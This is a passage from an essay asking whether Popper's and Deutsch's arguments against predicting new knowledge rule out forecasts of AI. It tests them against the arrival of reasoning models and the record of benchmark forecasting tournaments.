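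But a limit on the group's joint conclusions doesn't prevent one member from predicting another's work. A journal editor who has accepted papers for next spring already knows some of what others in her field will learn then. Popper could fairly reply that she isn't predicting new knowledge, because someone in the community already has these results. That makes the community the right unit when the question is about ideas that none of its members has had. The reply is weaker against a forecaster who only wants to know whether a result will come.

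Popper's proof does not apply to an outsider predicting someone else's discoveries. A physics teacher can correctly predict that her students will discover on Tuesday that a longer pendulum swings more slowly, and how this will affect their exam results, because she already knows the physics. At the frontier of a science, nobody already knows what the researchers will discover, so an outsider is no better informed than they are.

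Popper's timing argument also doesn't apply if the forecaster works faster than the field. Engineers can calculate in an afternoon how an aircraft wing will bend in a test that takes two years to prepare, because the theory already exists. Fast calculation doesn't help if the discovery to be predicted is the theory the calculation needs. Wolpert's theorem applies to both outsiders and fast forecasters. If the researchers can reliably infer the forecaster's conclusions, and the setups are independent, she can't also reliably infer theirs.

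### Probabilities and long-run averages

Popper set out to refute the idea that a predictor could calculate any event in advance, as precisely as anyone likes. A forecaster who gives a discovery a 30% chance of happening by 2030 claims much less, so proving that no such predictor can exist doesn't show that this kind of forecast is impossible.

Wolpert's result about partial accuracy concerns two devices that try to infer each other's conclusions. Each device has two equally likely setups, chosen independently of the other's. He measures accuracy on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is always right, and proves that the product of the two accuracies can't exceed 1/4. For example, both devices can reach 1/2 if each is always right on one of the two questions it can face about the other ("did it conclude yes?" and "did it conclude no?") and guesses on the remaining one. Averaged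 over the two questions, each device is then right 75% of the time, which would be a good record for many human forecasters.

That result is about how often a yes-or-no answer is correct, not whether a forecaster can correctly state the probability of an event, which Wolpert said was beyond the scope of the 2007 paper. Marshall reported in 2018 that he and his colleagues were still developing a more general theory for devices that need not be completely accurate.

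Long-run totals can be predictable even if every individual prediction fails. Suppose the predictor faces the box with the two bulbs on 100 days, and decides beforehand to press blue on 60 days and red on 40. All 100 predictions will be wrong, but it can correctly announce before the first day that the red bulb will light 60 times and the blue bulb 40 times, because the circuit responds only to the buttons. It can give exact totals because it knows the circuit and its own plan, but nobody has such a plan for research.

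Somebody could build a more elaborate device that detects the announced total and defeats that too. Nothing in research works so consistently against forecasts, though a published forecast can still change what happens. Ismael gives the example of an influential analyst whose favourable prediction drives up a share price. Similarly, a forecast that a discovery is near may attract researchers and money to the problem, so the discovery comes sooner.

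## Does the argument rule out forecasts of AI?

Popper aimed his argument at Marxists, but some of his readers now use it against people who forecast AI. Vaden Masrani did this in 2021 in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, the last of his four blog posts against longtermism. Longtermists believe that the most important thing about our actions is how they affect the very distant future. Many of them see advanced AI as one of the main dangers to that future, so part of their case depends on forecasts of when it will arrive. One critic had pointed out that scientists make respectable forecasts of the climate in 2100. Masrani replied that climate forecasts are based on laws, but AI forecasts only on trends.

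### Laws and trends

Masrani takes this distinction from Popper. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in the middle of 2061, because the law of gravitation will still hold then. A trend may not last that long. Masrani gives the example of parents who see their child grow from one foot tall at age one to two feet at age two, and expect the child to be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

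The historian Henry Adams made this mistake about technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he turned the repeated doubling of coal production into a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 and later extended it to human thought. He expected the rate of progress to become almost vertical by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later proposed a "Law of Accelerating Returns", modelled on the growth in computer power. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but holds that a new one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Popper would have called this a trend too, since nothing guarantees that the next technology will arrive in time.

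Masrani objects to extending trends arbitrarily far, not to all extrapolation, and he says his target is long-range prediction about the human species. But he also calls it "completely nonsensical" to predict that within fifty years we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. He doesn't say at what point between two and fifty years extrapolation stops being reasonable. The closest he comes is quoting Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters and finds no evidence that they can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and some lucky hits.

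Brett Hall, a podcaster who explains the ideas of Popper and Deutsch, has criticised a much shorter forecast. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes month by month how AI might become far more capable than people in 2027. Hall and others object that the story depends on discoveries nobody has made. They add that admitting the dates may be wrong doesn't answer the objection, because it still assumes the discoveries will come. This is a good objection to reading the story's details as a prediction, but it is weaker against someone who claims only a 10% chance of something similar by a given year.

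Saffron Huang's objection to *AI 2027* sounds similar but has a different basis. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argues that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately makes good outcomes less likely, and she stresses that people can choose what happens. Her objection would apply even if the forecast were correct.

### Daniel's replies

The critic who raised climate science was Max Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. His main claim, as Masrani summarises it before answering, is that the two kinds of forecast differ only in degree. Climate forecasts also depend on future knowledge, because the temperature in 2100 depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit, and that depends on batteries, nuclear fusion and other technologies that engineers are still developing.

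Masrani partly concedes this in an appendix. He accepts that long-range climate models are weak, and cites a 2008 survey in which only 19% of climate scientists thought the models did a good job of predicting sea levels fifty years ahead. He defends more modest claims, for example that more greenhouse gas in the air will warm the planet. He then asks what the corresponding laws are for AI. The nearest equivalents are measured relations between compute and performance, but these hold for a particular training method, and forecasters can't use them to predict when somebody will find a better one.

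Even a forecast based on physical laws can turn out wrong because of new knowledge. Deutsch, who agrees with Masrani about AI, points out that our prediction of Mars's orbit will be correct only if nothing intervenes, and people might one day learn how to move the planet and want to do it. That possibility is remote enough for astronomers to ignore, but AI forecasters can't ignore new training methods, because researchers look for them every day. Daniel therefore seems right that the two kinds of forecast differ in degree, though the difference is very large.

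Daniel also asks why longtermists can't make conditional forecasts, which Popper allowed. For example, a forecaster can say how much computing power a given sum will buy in ten years if chips keep improving at the present rate. Similarly, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, reports the warming that would follow from each of several emissions paths, generally without saying how likely each path is.

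Stating the conditions makes a forecast acceptable by Popper's standards, but readers still need at least a rough idea of how likely those conditions are. A town that wants to build a sea wall has to decide which path to build for. An AI developer who hears that a model will reach a capability threshold in three years "if no new method arrives" has to decide how seriously to take the condition.

Daniel's third reply is that the argument would rule out ordinary planning. Popper said nobody could predict technological and economic development, yet governments still have to decide how many power stations to build. If the possibility of new knowledge made a forecast worthless, they would have no reason to prefer one plan to another. Masrani can answer that he objects only to predictions about the distant future of humanity. That answers the objection, but then his argument doesn't apply to most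 forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities, which look a few years ahead.

The two also disagree about some famous failed forecasts. *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famines in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that industry and population would collapse within a century if growth continued unchanged. Daniel thinks such books show what happens when people plan using only the parts of the future that look predictable. Masrani thinks the books mistook trends for laws. These diagnoses are compatible, at least for the famines. Like Malthus's forecast, the famine forecast failed because it extended population growth, which was easy to measure, and left out what farmers would learn. Daniel would have forecasters include a rough estimate of what was left out, while Masrani would have them stop forecasting.

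### Deutsch's distinction between prediction and prophecy

Deutsch gives a more general reason for stopping. He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. A good explanation, for him, is one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts. Popper draws the distinction slightly differently, using "prophecy" to mean an unconditional forecast.

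In an interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch illustrates this with somebody trying to forecast energy production in 1900. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could produce energy, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. Deutsch then supposes that the forecaster somehow learns about nuclear power. The forecaster might conclude that it would replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide would not build up. He would be wrong again, because he could not foresee the environmental movement that turned people against nuclear energy. Even knowing about one idea, he could not predict its effect, because the effect depended on other ideas.

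Deutsch applies the rule to himself. Walker asked him about a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that seems to say people will overcome ageing within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had given a number of years, it was a prophecy and he should not have written it. He said he could claim only that no known law of physics limits how long people can live.

So far this is close to Popper and MacIntyre. But Zender, in *The Unknowable Future*, quotes a sentence from the same book that goes further. Where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events, Deutsch writes, no good explanation can predict the outcome "or the probability of an outcome". Most of the disagreement about AI forecasts depends on this claim about probability. Without it, a forecaster can admit she doesn't know the next idea and still give a 25% chance of a paradigm shift within three years,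 as the Astral Codex Ten essay does. If Deutsch is right, the 25% is as much a prophecy as a named date would be, and no count of past shifts can support it.

### Can an unknown idea have a probability?

One reason for thinking that it can't is that probabilities have to cover all the possible outcomes, and nobody can list them. *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a forum discussion of a talk he gave in 2011, reports his view that the human future isn't like Russian roulette. A player knows what can happen, but we don't know the possible outcomes of history, the steps that lead to them or the choices people will have along the way. Walker connects this with the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought his own theory of rational choice applied only to "small worlds", where people can look at all the possibilities before they act. In 1900, for example, people hadn't thought of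 the internet, so they couldn't have given it a probability, even a low one.

This is a strong reason not to assign probabilities to the content of new ideas. It is a weaker reason not to assign a probability to whether one will occur, because that question has only two possible outcomes. For example, either some new training method will raise the top benchmark score by at least ten points before 2030, or none will.

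Deutsch's other reason is that forecasters have no basis for the probability they need. He told Walker that we can use frequencies to predict probabilities when we have a good explanation of the physical process that produces them, "but not otherwise". For example, shuffling explains why each card is equally likely to be on top. Astronomers understand how the asteroid belt behaves, so they can calculate the chance that a rock from it will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. Deutsch thinks they cannot do this for objects from the distant Oort cloud or from other parts of the galaxy.

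Discoveries may also change the process that produces them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless, but a black one would destroy civilisation, and if we keep drawing, we eventually get one. Deutsch objects that every harmless ball removes some of the black ones, because new knowledge also protects us against dangers we haven't met. If he is right, we can learn little from earlier draws about the chances on the next. The same problem could arise in AI research, where a new method may make the next one easier to find, or may use up the easy improvements.

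Even the person who knows a problem best may not know how near they are to solving it. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on repairing a gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He looked once more at why his method had failed and suddenly saw how to fix it. But one surprise can't show that probabilities are meaningless. If a hundred mathematicians each thought they had a 5% chance of solving their problem that day, we should expect about five of them to solve it and be surprised.

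A participant in the *David Deutsch on how to think about the future* discussion proposes a way to get a probability from anyone. Suppose you have to choose between £30 if a new training method takes over by 2030 and £10 if none does. If the two offers seem equally good to you, you are acting as though the chance is 25%, since 30 × 0.25 equals 10 × 0.75. By varying the sums, someone can find the point at which you would switch from one offer to the other, on any question.

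Deutsch has a good answer to this. He thinks probability is a property of the pack of cards, not of our thoughts about it, so a forced bet shows only how somebody bets. People would name a switching point even for a question they knew nothing about, so the bet shows that we can attach numbers to unknown ideas, but not that those numbers are good forecasts.

Deutsch's position allows more forecasting than the sentence in his book suggests. When Walker asked whether we should use base rates to estimate the risk of human extinction, Deutsch said "absolutely not", but the example was the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. That estimate is Ord's overall judgement, not a count of past events, so rejecting it doesn't settle whether counts are useful. Deutsch also praised a book from around 1970 for explaining why the Soviet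 system could not survive. The book predicted that the Soviet Union would not last much beyond 1984, and it lasted until 1991. That forecast gave a rough date for an event that depended on what millions of people would come to think. If an explanation can justify such a forecast, an explanation of how research works might justify forecasting a rate of discovery. For example, if many groups independently try many methods, each with a small chance of success, the number of successes per decade would roughly follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the number of groups and their chances did not change much.

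### What evidence would settle it

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Deutsch's claim would be hard to maintain if forecasters were well calibrated on events that depend on new knowledge and also beat a simple guess. The forecasts would have to be made before the events, as Rosenberg's standard requires.

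Testing a forecaster's probabilities also takes many forecasts. Suppose she gives each of fifty unrelated discoveries a 20% chance. If she is right, about ten will happen, and anywhere from five to fifteen would be unsurprising. If the real chance is 40%, about twenty will happen, so the test would usually show that she was wrong. With only five discoveries, the expected numbers are one and two, and we could rarely tell from the result which chance was right. AI has had too few paradigm shifts for such a test, so a forecaster would have to add discoveries from other fields and defend the assumption that they are similar enough.

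Tetlock's forecasting tournaments are the best-known evidence that some people can give calibrated probabilities for human affairs. Deutsch told Walker that he did not know this research, so his claim isn't a response to it. Most of the tournament questions were about politics and economics over a year or so. The answers could depend on what politicians learned, but few depended on a scientific discovery. The tournaments are therefore evidence against a ban on all probabilities for human events, but much weaker evidence about whether new technical ideas can be predicted.

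Even a good record might not persuade Deutsch, because he thinks that frequencies without an explanation usually mislead us, especially when something important depends on them. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) repeats Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the farmer, because he has fed it every day. Its forecast is wrong only on the day that matters, when he kills it. But if the chicken had counted how many chickens on the farm reached the age of three, it would have had good reason to worry, even without understanding farming. The story shows the danger of choosing a reference class carelessly more than the danger of relying on frequencies.

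The evidence so far doesn't justify Deutsch's ban, but it doesn't justify confidence in any particular rate for AI either.

### Neither soon nor far off

Even if Deutsch is right that nobody can put a probability on the date of the next great idea, the idea could still come soon. Predicting that it won't come within fifty years requires the same knowledge as predicting that it will. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson declared that physicists had found all of the more important fundamental laws, and that new discoveries were very unlikely to replace them. Physicists discovered radioactivity two years later, and relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades. Zender uses Michelson's claim as an example of prophecy.

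Several of Popper's followers nevertheless conclude that AGI is a long way off. *AGI isn't close*, an essay for a competition about the future of AI, draws on Popper and Deutsch to reach this conclusion. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk Deutsch gave in Cambridge, reports that he thinks AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that he sees no sign that it is imminent. According to Velthoven and Marcus, this is because he thinks nobody can build an AGI before philosophers understand how people create explanations. He compares hoping otherwise to expecting a skyscraper to fly if it is tall enough.

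If that reason is correct, it shows that an idea is missing but not how long people will take to find it. To conclude that they won't find it soon, Deutsch needs a further premise, such as a base rate showing that ideas of this kind usually take many decades. Masrani has a similar difficulty when he calls "AGI within fifty years" nonsense, because his reasons apply equally to "no AGI within fifty years".

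Others have been confident of an early date despite the same ignorance. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that the arrival of superhuman intelligence was more certain than the route to it. According to Fisher and Severini, he said that the process "cannot yet be predicted" but that this was "not important". Ten years later he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI in the mid-2040s, although his theory requires technologies that nobody can describe yet. Both men based their dates on trends in computing and assumed that the missing ideas would arrive in time.

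Masrani's point that trends stop doesn't favour a late date either, because a trend can also stop by getting steeper. The forecaster who extended the trend line on Epoch's index in February 2024 was wrong because o1 scored above it.

Deutsch thinks attempts to know the unknowable are biased towards pessimism, because forecasters can see the problems that are coming but not the solutions people will find. A participant in the *David Deutsch on how to think about the future* discussion asks how anyone can know the direction of the error if the future is unknowable. Another adds that a forecaster who knows she is too pessimistic should raise her estimates until she no longer knows which way she is wrong. Deutsch can reply that he has an explanation for the bias, which seems fair. But the same explanation implies that a forecaster who considers only today's training methods will tend to expect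 AI abilities too late, because she leaves out the better methods people will find.

Deutsch's definition of AGI is also much more demanding than most capability thresholds. He means a program that creates new explanations as people do, and he says that progress in AI is not progress towards it. A model might cross a dangerous threshold without meeting that definition. A developer would therefore learn very little about when to have safeguards ready, even from a sound argument that AGI is far off.

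## Did anyone foresee reasoning models?

Deutsch's argument concerns ideas that nobody has had yet. The reasoning models of 2024 are a useful test because researchers had published most of the parts years earlier, and forecasters had recorded the scores they expected before the models appeared. Many people had the idea, but they did not know that it would work on large language models, and almost nobody outside OpenAI said when it might.

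### How the method works

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model writes many attempts at each question. It chooses each word partly at random, so the attempts differ and some may succeed while others fail. Training makes the model more likely to repeat chains of steps that ended in right answers, and most versions of the algorithm also make the failed chains less likely. As training goes on, the model solves some questions it previously failed, which provides new chains to train on.

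After training, the model can also use more compute when it answers. It writes a longer chain of thought, in which it may try one approach, find a mistake and start again. Users wait longer and pay more, but on hard problems they often get a better answer.

The method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, about six of 64 attempts will succeed and the algorithm has something to reinforce. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, all 64 will almost certainly fail. When a solution takes twenty steps and any wrong step spoils it, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will succeed about once in 1,250 attempts, while one that does so 90% of the time will succeed about once in eight. The same method can therefore fail on one model and work on a somewhat better one, so researchers could know about it for years without knowing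 that it would ever be useful.

### The published parts

Some of the evidence that thinking longer improves results came from games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained copies of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to play the board game Hex. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, so a developer can spend compute on training the network or on searching longer during a game. Jones found that one can replace the other according to a simple relationship. This surprised Jones, who had expected compute during play to be much "cheaper" than compute during training. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

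Answering a question, unlike playing Hex, has no fixed rules or clear winner, so a language model needs another way to tell good reasoning from bad. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) offered one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems, on which even the largest language models did badly. They had one model write many solutions to each problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to pick the solution most likely to be right. This greatly improved the scores, but the first model did not learn from the verifier's choices.

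Zelikman and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, added that step in March 2022. Their model wrote out its reasoning, they kept the chains that reached the right answer, and they trained the model on those chains before repeating the process. When the model failed a question, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there, a step that *EpiCaR* (2026) calls rationalization. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) expresses the training goal in symbols. Write *q* for a question, *S* for a chain of steps, *a* for an answer and π for the probability the model gives to a piece of text. Training then minimises the average of

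−log π(*a*, *S* | *q*)

over the chains that ended correctly. This quantity gets smaller as the model becomes more likely to write those chains. The procedure is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one.

According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of the field, the gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. But Zelikman and colleagues also reported that GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, was too weak to get started, even on arithmetic. Questions with only two possible answers were also a problem, because a model can guess correctly after bad reasoning and then learn that reasoning.

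OpenAI used a similar loop in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in May 2023. Before training a verifier on people's judgements of individual steps in a solution, its researchers had GPT-4 write solutions, kept the ones with correct answers and trained the model on them. They did this only to get the solutions into a tidy format, and wrote that the training was "not intended to teach the generator new skills".

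In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the statistician Jacob Steinhardt tried to explain why GPT-4 had scored 18 points above the previous record on MATH, a set of competition problems. A larger model and more training data accounted for only part of the gain, and he suspected that a filtering step in OpenAI's training had also contributed. He pointed out that Huang and colleagues had used a similar step in 2022 to raise a score on grade-school problems from 74% to 82%. If he was right, OpenAI had published evidence for the method sixteen months before o1 without presenting it as such.

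### What people predicted before September 2024

Several people had described the idea behind reasoning models. Zelikman and colleagues called their approach "very general" and expected it to serve as the basis of more sophisticated techniques in many domains. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built programs that beat professionals at poker, announced that he was joining OpenAI to make the methods behind game-playing programs work generally. He noted that such programs had benefited from thinking longer before each move. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, came closer in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to check its own work, plan and search over possible solutions.

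A forecaster in early 2024 could have listed reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning as a candidate method, because it had already been described in print. She therefore did not face the problem of MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster, who could not have predicted the wheel without inventing it. But she would also have listed other methods, such as step-by-step verifiers and AlphaZero-style search, and she could not have told from the published work which one would succeed.

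Predictions that reasoning models would arrive were more cautious. Brown wrote about what might follow if the research succeeded. Aschenbrenner thought success might need only modest improvements, but he did not give a probability.

Press reports gave outsiders some evidence that OpenAI was working on reasoning models. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some of the company's researchers had written to the board about a project called Q*. Given enough compute, it could reportedly solve certain grade-school maths problems, which had made some staff optimistic. Reuters could not verify the claims. In July 2024, it reported that the project was now called Strawberry and, according to one source, resembled STaR.

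By then some people at OpenAI must have had good evidence that the method worked. So whether a method counts as "not yet known to work" depends on whom we ask, and an outsider's forecast can fail because the knowledge exists but is secret. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one participant in a forecasting contest says he withdrew from a question about another benchmark because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

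The predictions were weakest on timing. Brown said only that much better models might come "one day". The most specific public statement came in late August 2024, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI hoped to release Strawberry as early as that autumn. The report was accurate, since o1-preview came out on 12 September, but it described a product that already existed and came too late for a developer who needed a year to prepare safeguards.

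Forecasters had numbers for the size of the effect, though these came from board games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that playing strength at Hex rose with the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate on every board size, so each tenfold increase in compute brought roughly the same gain. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to some of Jones's results and extrapolated it to predict accurately how much the program would gain from longer searches.

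Aschenbrenner applied Jones's exchange rate to language models. He wrote that if it held, using 10,000 times more compute to answer a question might be worth about 1,000 times more pretraining, which he compared with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This is a conditional forecast of the kind Popper allowed. Aschenbrenner got the direction right and warned that the gain could be very large, but his forecast is too vague to score because he did not say which tests would improve or by how much. He had left OpenAI only that spring, so he may have known more than other forecasters.

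### How the numerical forecasts fared

The largest set of relevant forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the organisers collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in earlier contests. The participants answered up to 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded accuracy and good arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the outcomes of 38 questions were known by mid-2025.

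Four of these outcomes concerned AI benchmarks or contests. MATH and MMLU have already come up, and QuALITY tests how well a model understands long passages. The remaining question was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had put on what later happened:

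| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did badly. It is fairer to count this as one large surprise than as four, because whatever speeds up AI in general raises all four results together. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about one in 32,000. The experts gave 25% for MMLU and 43.5% for QuALITY, and a well-calibrated forecaster would miss by that much fairly often.

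Over all the resolved questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend, but many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such a program.

### Was the new method to blame?

The table only partly supports Popper's view. The forecasters of 2022 expected too little progress partly because they didn't know that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning would work, but much of the unexpected progress came before o1.

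The clearest case is MMLU, where o1 added only a few points, so older methods had already produced nearly all of the gain that the forecasters missed. QuALITY tests reading, where reasoning models had less of an advantage than in mathematics.

For MATH, the answer depends on the forecasts' target date, and the sources disagree about it. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote on X that participants had predicted the best scores "by June 2025", which would include reasoning models. Steinhardt, writing in 2023, says the tournament asked about 2024 and 2030. The forecasts fit 2024 better. The experts gave only about a 5% chance of a MATH score above 95% in 2024, and the best score had reached 94.8% by the end of that year, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021). If the organisers had scored the experts against a result that high, the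 probability would likely have been well below 21.4%, so they more likely used a lower score from before o1.

Steinhardt's own contest shows more clearly that forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics before o1. In August 2021 he paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. They predicted 12.7% on MATH for 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, reached by Google's Minerva, a language model with further training on mathematical text, more than two years before o1. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress. In their first round of forecasts, made at about the time Minerva came out, they were 95% sure that the MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%.

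Hypermind's forecasters then gave a median forecast of 72.5% for MMLU in 2023. While the question was still open, Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing systems would give about 74%. The forecasters could have done better by combining published results, without foreseeing a discovery.

Forecasters also overestimated progress at times. The MATH score for June 2023 was 69.6%, below the median of 76.3% on the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, although Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Steinhardt's forecast, made a year ahead, was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year of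 Steinhardt's contest, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament also expected too much in other fields. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. A rule such as "technology always moves faster than forecasters think" would have made those forecasts worse.

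Popper's followers can still reasonably reply that Minerva relied on two new ideas, asking the model to write out its steps and taking the most common answer from many attempts. Researchers did not publish the results that made these techniques popular until early 2022, after Steinhardt's forecasters had given their first numbers. Some of what looks like general pessimism may therefore be a failure to allow for small new ideas. But small ideas arrive often enough to affect every year's scores, so a forecaster can allow for them by looking at how much they added in earlier years. Steinhardt did roughly this in 2022 when he listed possible improvements to the MATH score, estimated how many points each might add, and assumed that only some of them would arrive.

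The International Math Olympiad is the best candidate for a forecasting miss caused by the new method. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. In February 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had suggested an 8% probability of a gold by 2025, in a comment quoted on the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* The experts in the tournament later in 2022 gave almost the same probability.

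Even so, part of that surprise had other causes. In July 2024, before o1, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry had finished one point short of gold. Like reasoning models, AlphaProof was trained by reinforcement learning, but it wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check instead of ordinary language. The choice of problems also helped. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond them. If the fifth problem had been harder, the 8% forecasts would have looked fine for another year, but only until the 2026 contest, where several systems earned full marks, as *Hurtling through 2026* reports.

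Forecasters also underestimated the method after they knew about it. One trader on the Manifold market reacted to o1 by saying that language models seemed to need only more time on hard problems to do well in maths contests. Yet ten months later, within days of the 2025 contest, the market's probability of a gold was only 45%. The forecast for programming was also too late. On Metaculus, the listed forecast for qumeric (2022), *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI)?*, is 28 November 2025, but Metaculus resolved the question as of 3 February 2025, nearly ten months earlier.

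A question's final forecast can hide whether anyone foresaw reasoning models. romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (2024) asked Metaculus forecasters about a test of hard science questions. The crowd's last forecast was 87.6%, and the result was 87.7%. The question opened in March 2024, six months before o1, but stayed open until the end of December, after OpenAI had announced the winning score. Only the forecasts from before September could show whether anybody expected the jump in scores.

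### How quickly rivals followed

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. Google released an experimental one in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published its full model, R1, which solved about 80% of the AIME problems, roughly as many as the full o1. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, presented Kimi k1.5 the same day, with similar results. Two rivals had caught up with OpenAI's published scores a little over four months after o1-preview.

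The method was simpler than much of the earlier research had suggested. DeepSeek's paper describes R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples of reasoning to imitate. Its AIME score rose from about 16% to 71% during training. DeepSeek also tried step-by-step verifiers and AlphaZero's kind of search, but reported that neither worked well enough, and Moonshot did without both. A forecaster who had put most of her probability on those two techniques would have been wrong about the details of the method but right about its general form. The reinforcement-learning stage cost perhaps a million dollars for R1, so many companies could afford to try it once they had a strong pretrained model.

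OpenAI kept its algorithm, its training data and the models' full chains of reasoning secret. But it said that o1 had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, and it showed that scores kept rising as it added compute. Rival labs then knew that the approach worked, which gave them a much better reason to spend money on it than a promising paper would have. Their quick replication is therefore not a case of multiple discovery, in which several people find the same thing independently.

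Work from before o1 provides better evidence of independent progress. In February 2024 DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath, a small model it had trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The training raised the model's MATH score only modestly, from about 47% to 52%, but the paper introduced the algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1. Google developed AlphaProof separately, and Zelikman and colleagues had built STaR outside OpenAI. At least three groups besides OpenAI were therefore working on closely related methods, and none of them depended on an insight that only one person had.

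This makes the case quite different from Wiles's proof, where progress depended on one man noticing why his method had failed. If Brown and his colleagues had given up, somebody else would probably have shown that the method worked, though it is hard to say how much later. If the Reuters report was right, OpenAI had an early version by November 2023, fourteen months before R1. DeepSeek developed R1 knowing that OpenAI had succeeded. Without that knowledge, its managers might have seen a gain of five points on MATH and used their compute for something else.

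## Do new ideas break capability trends or sustain them?

o1 scored well above the line that a forecaster would have drawn in early 2024, so it is natural to think of a new idea as something that interrupts a trend. But the earlier line also depended on new ideas. Researchers had invented the transformer, learned how best to divide compute between a bigger network and more text, and made many smaller improvements. On the interruption view, a trend continues until a large new idea breaks it. On the relay view, the trend is itself the sum of many ideas, each taking over as the gains from the last one run out. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is an ambitious version of the relay view.

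Extending a trend line already accounts for future ideas if the relay view is right, but leaves them out if the interruption view is right. Suppose an index rises by an average of six points a year. Twelve ideas a year worth half a point each would produce that rate, and so would one idea every two years worth twelve points. The totals would be similar after a few decades, but many small ideas would make nearly every year look alike, while rare large ones would leave most years flat and produce big jumps in the others.

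A large new idea can make capability scores jump at once, start rising faster, or both. If the trend stays straight, ideas may still have mattered, because they may have arrived at the usual rate. Small jumps are hard to see in AI because developers release leading models only every few months and most scores on Epoch's index are uncertain by several points.

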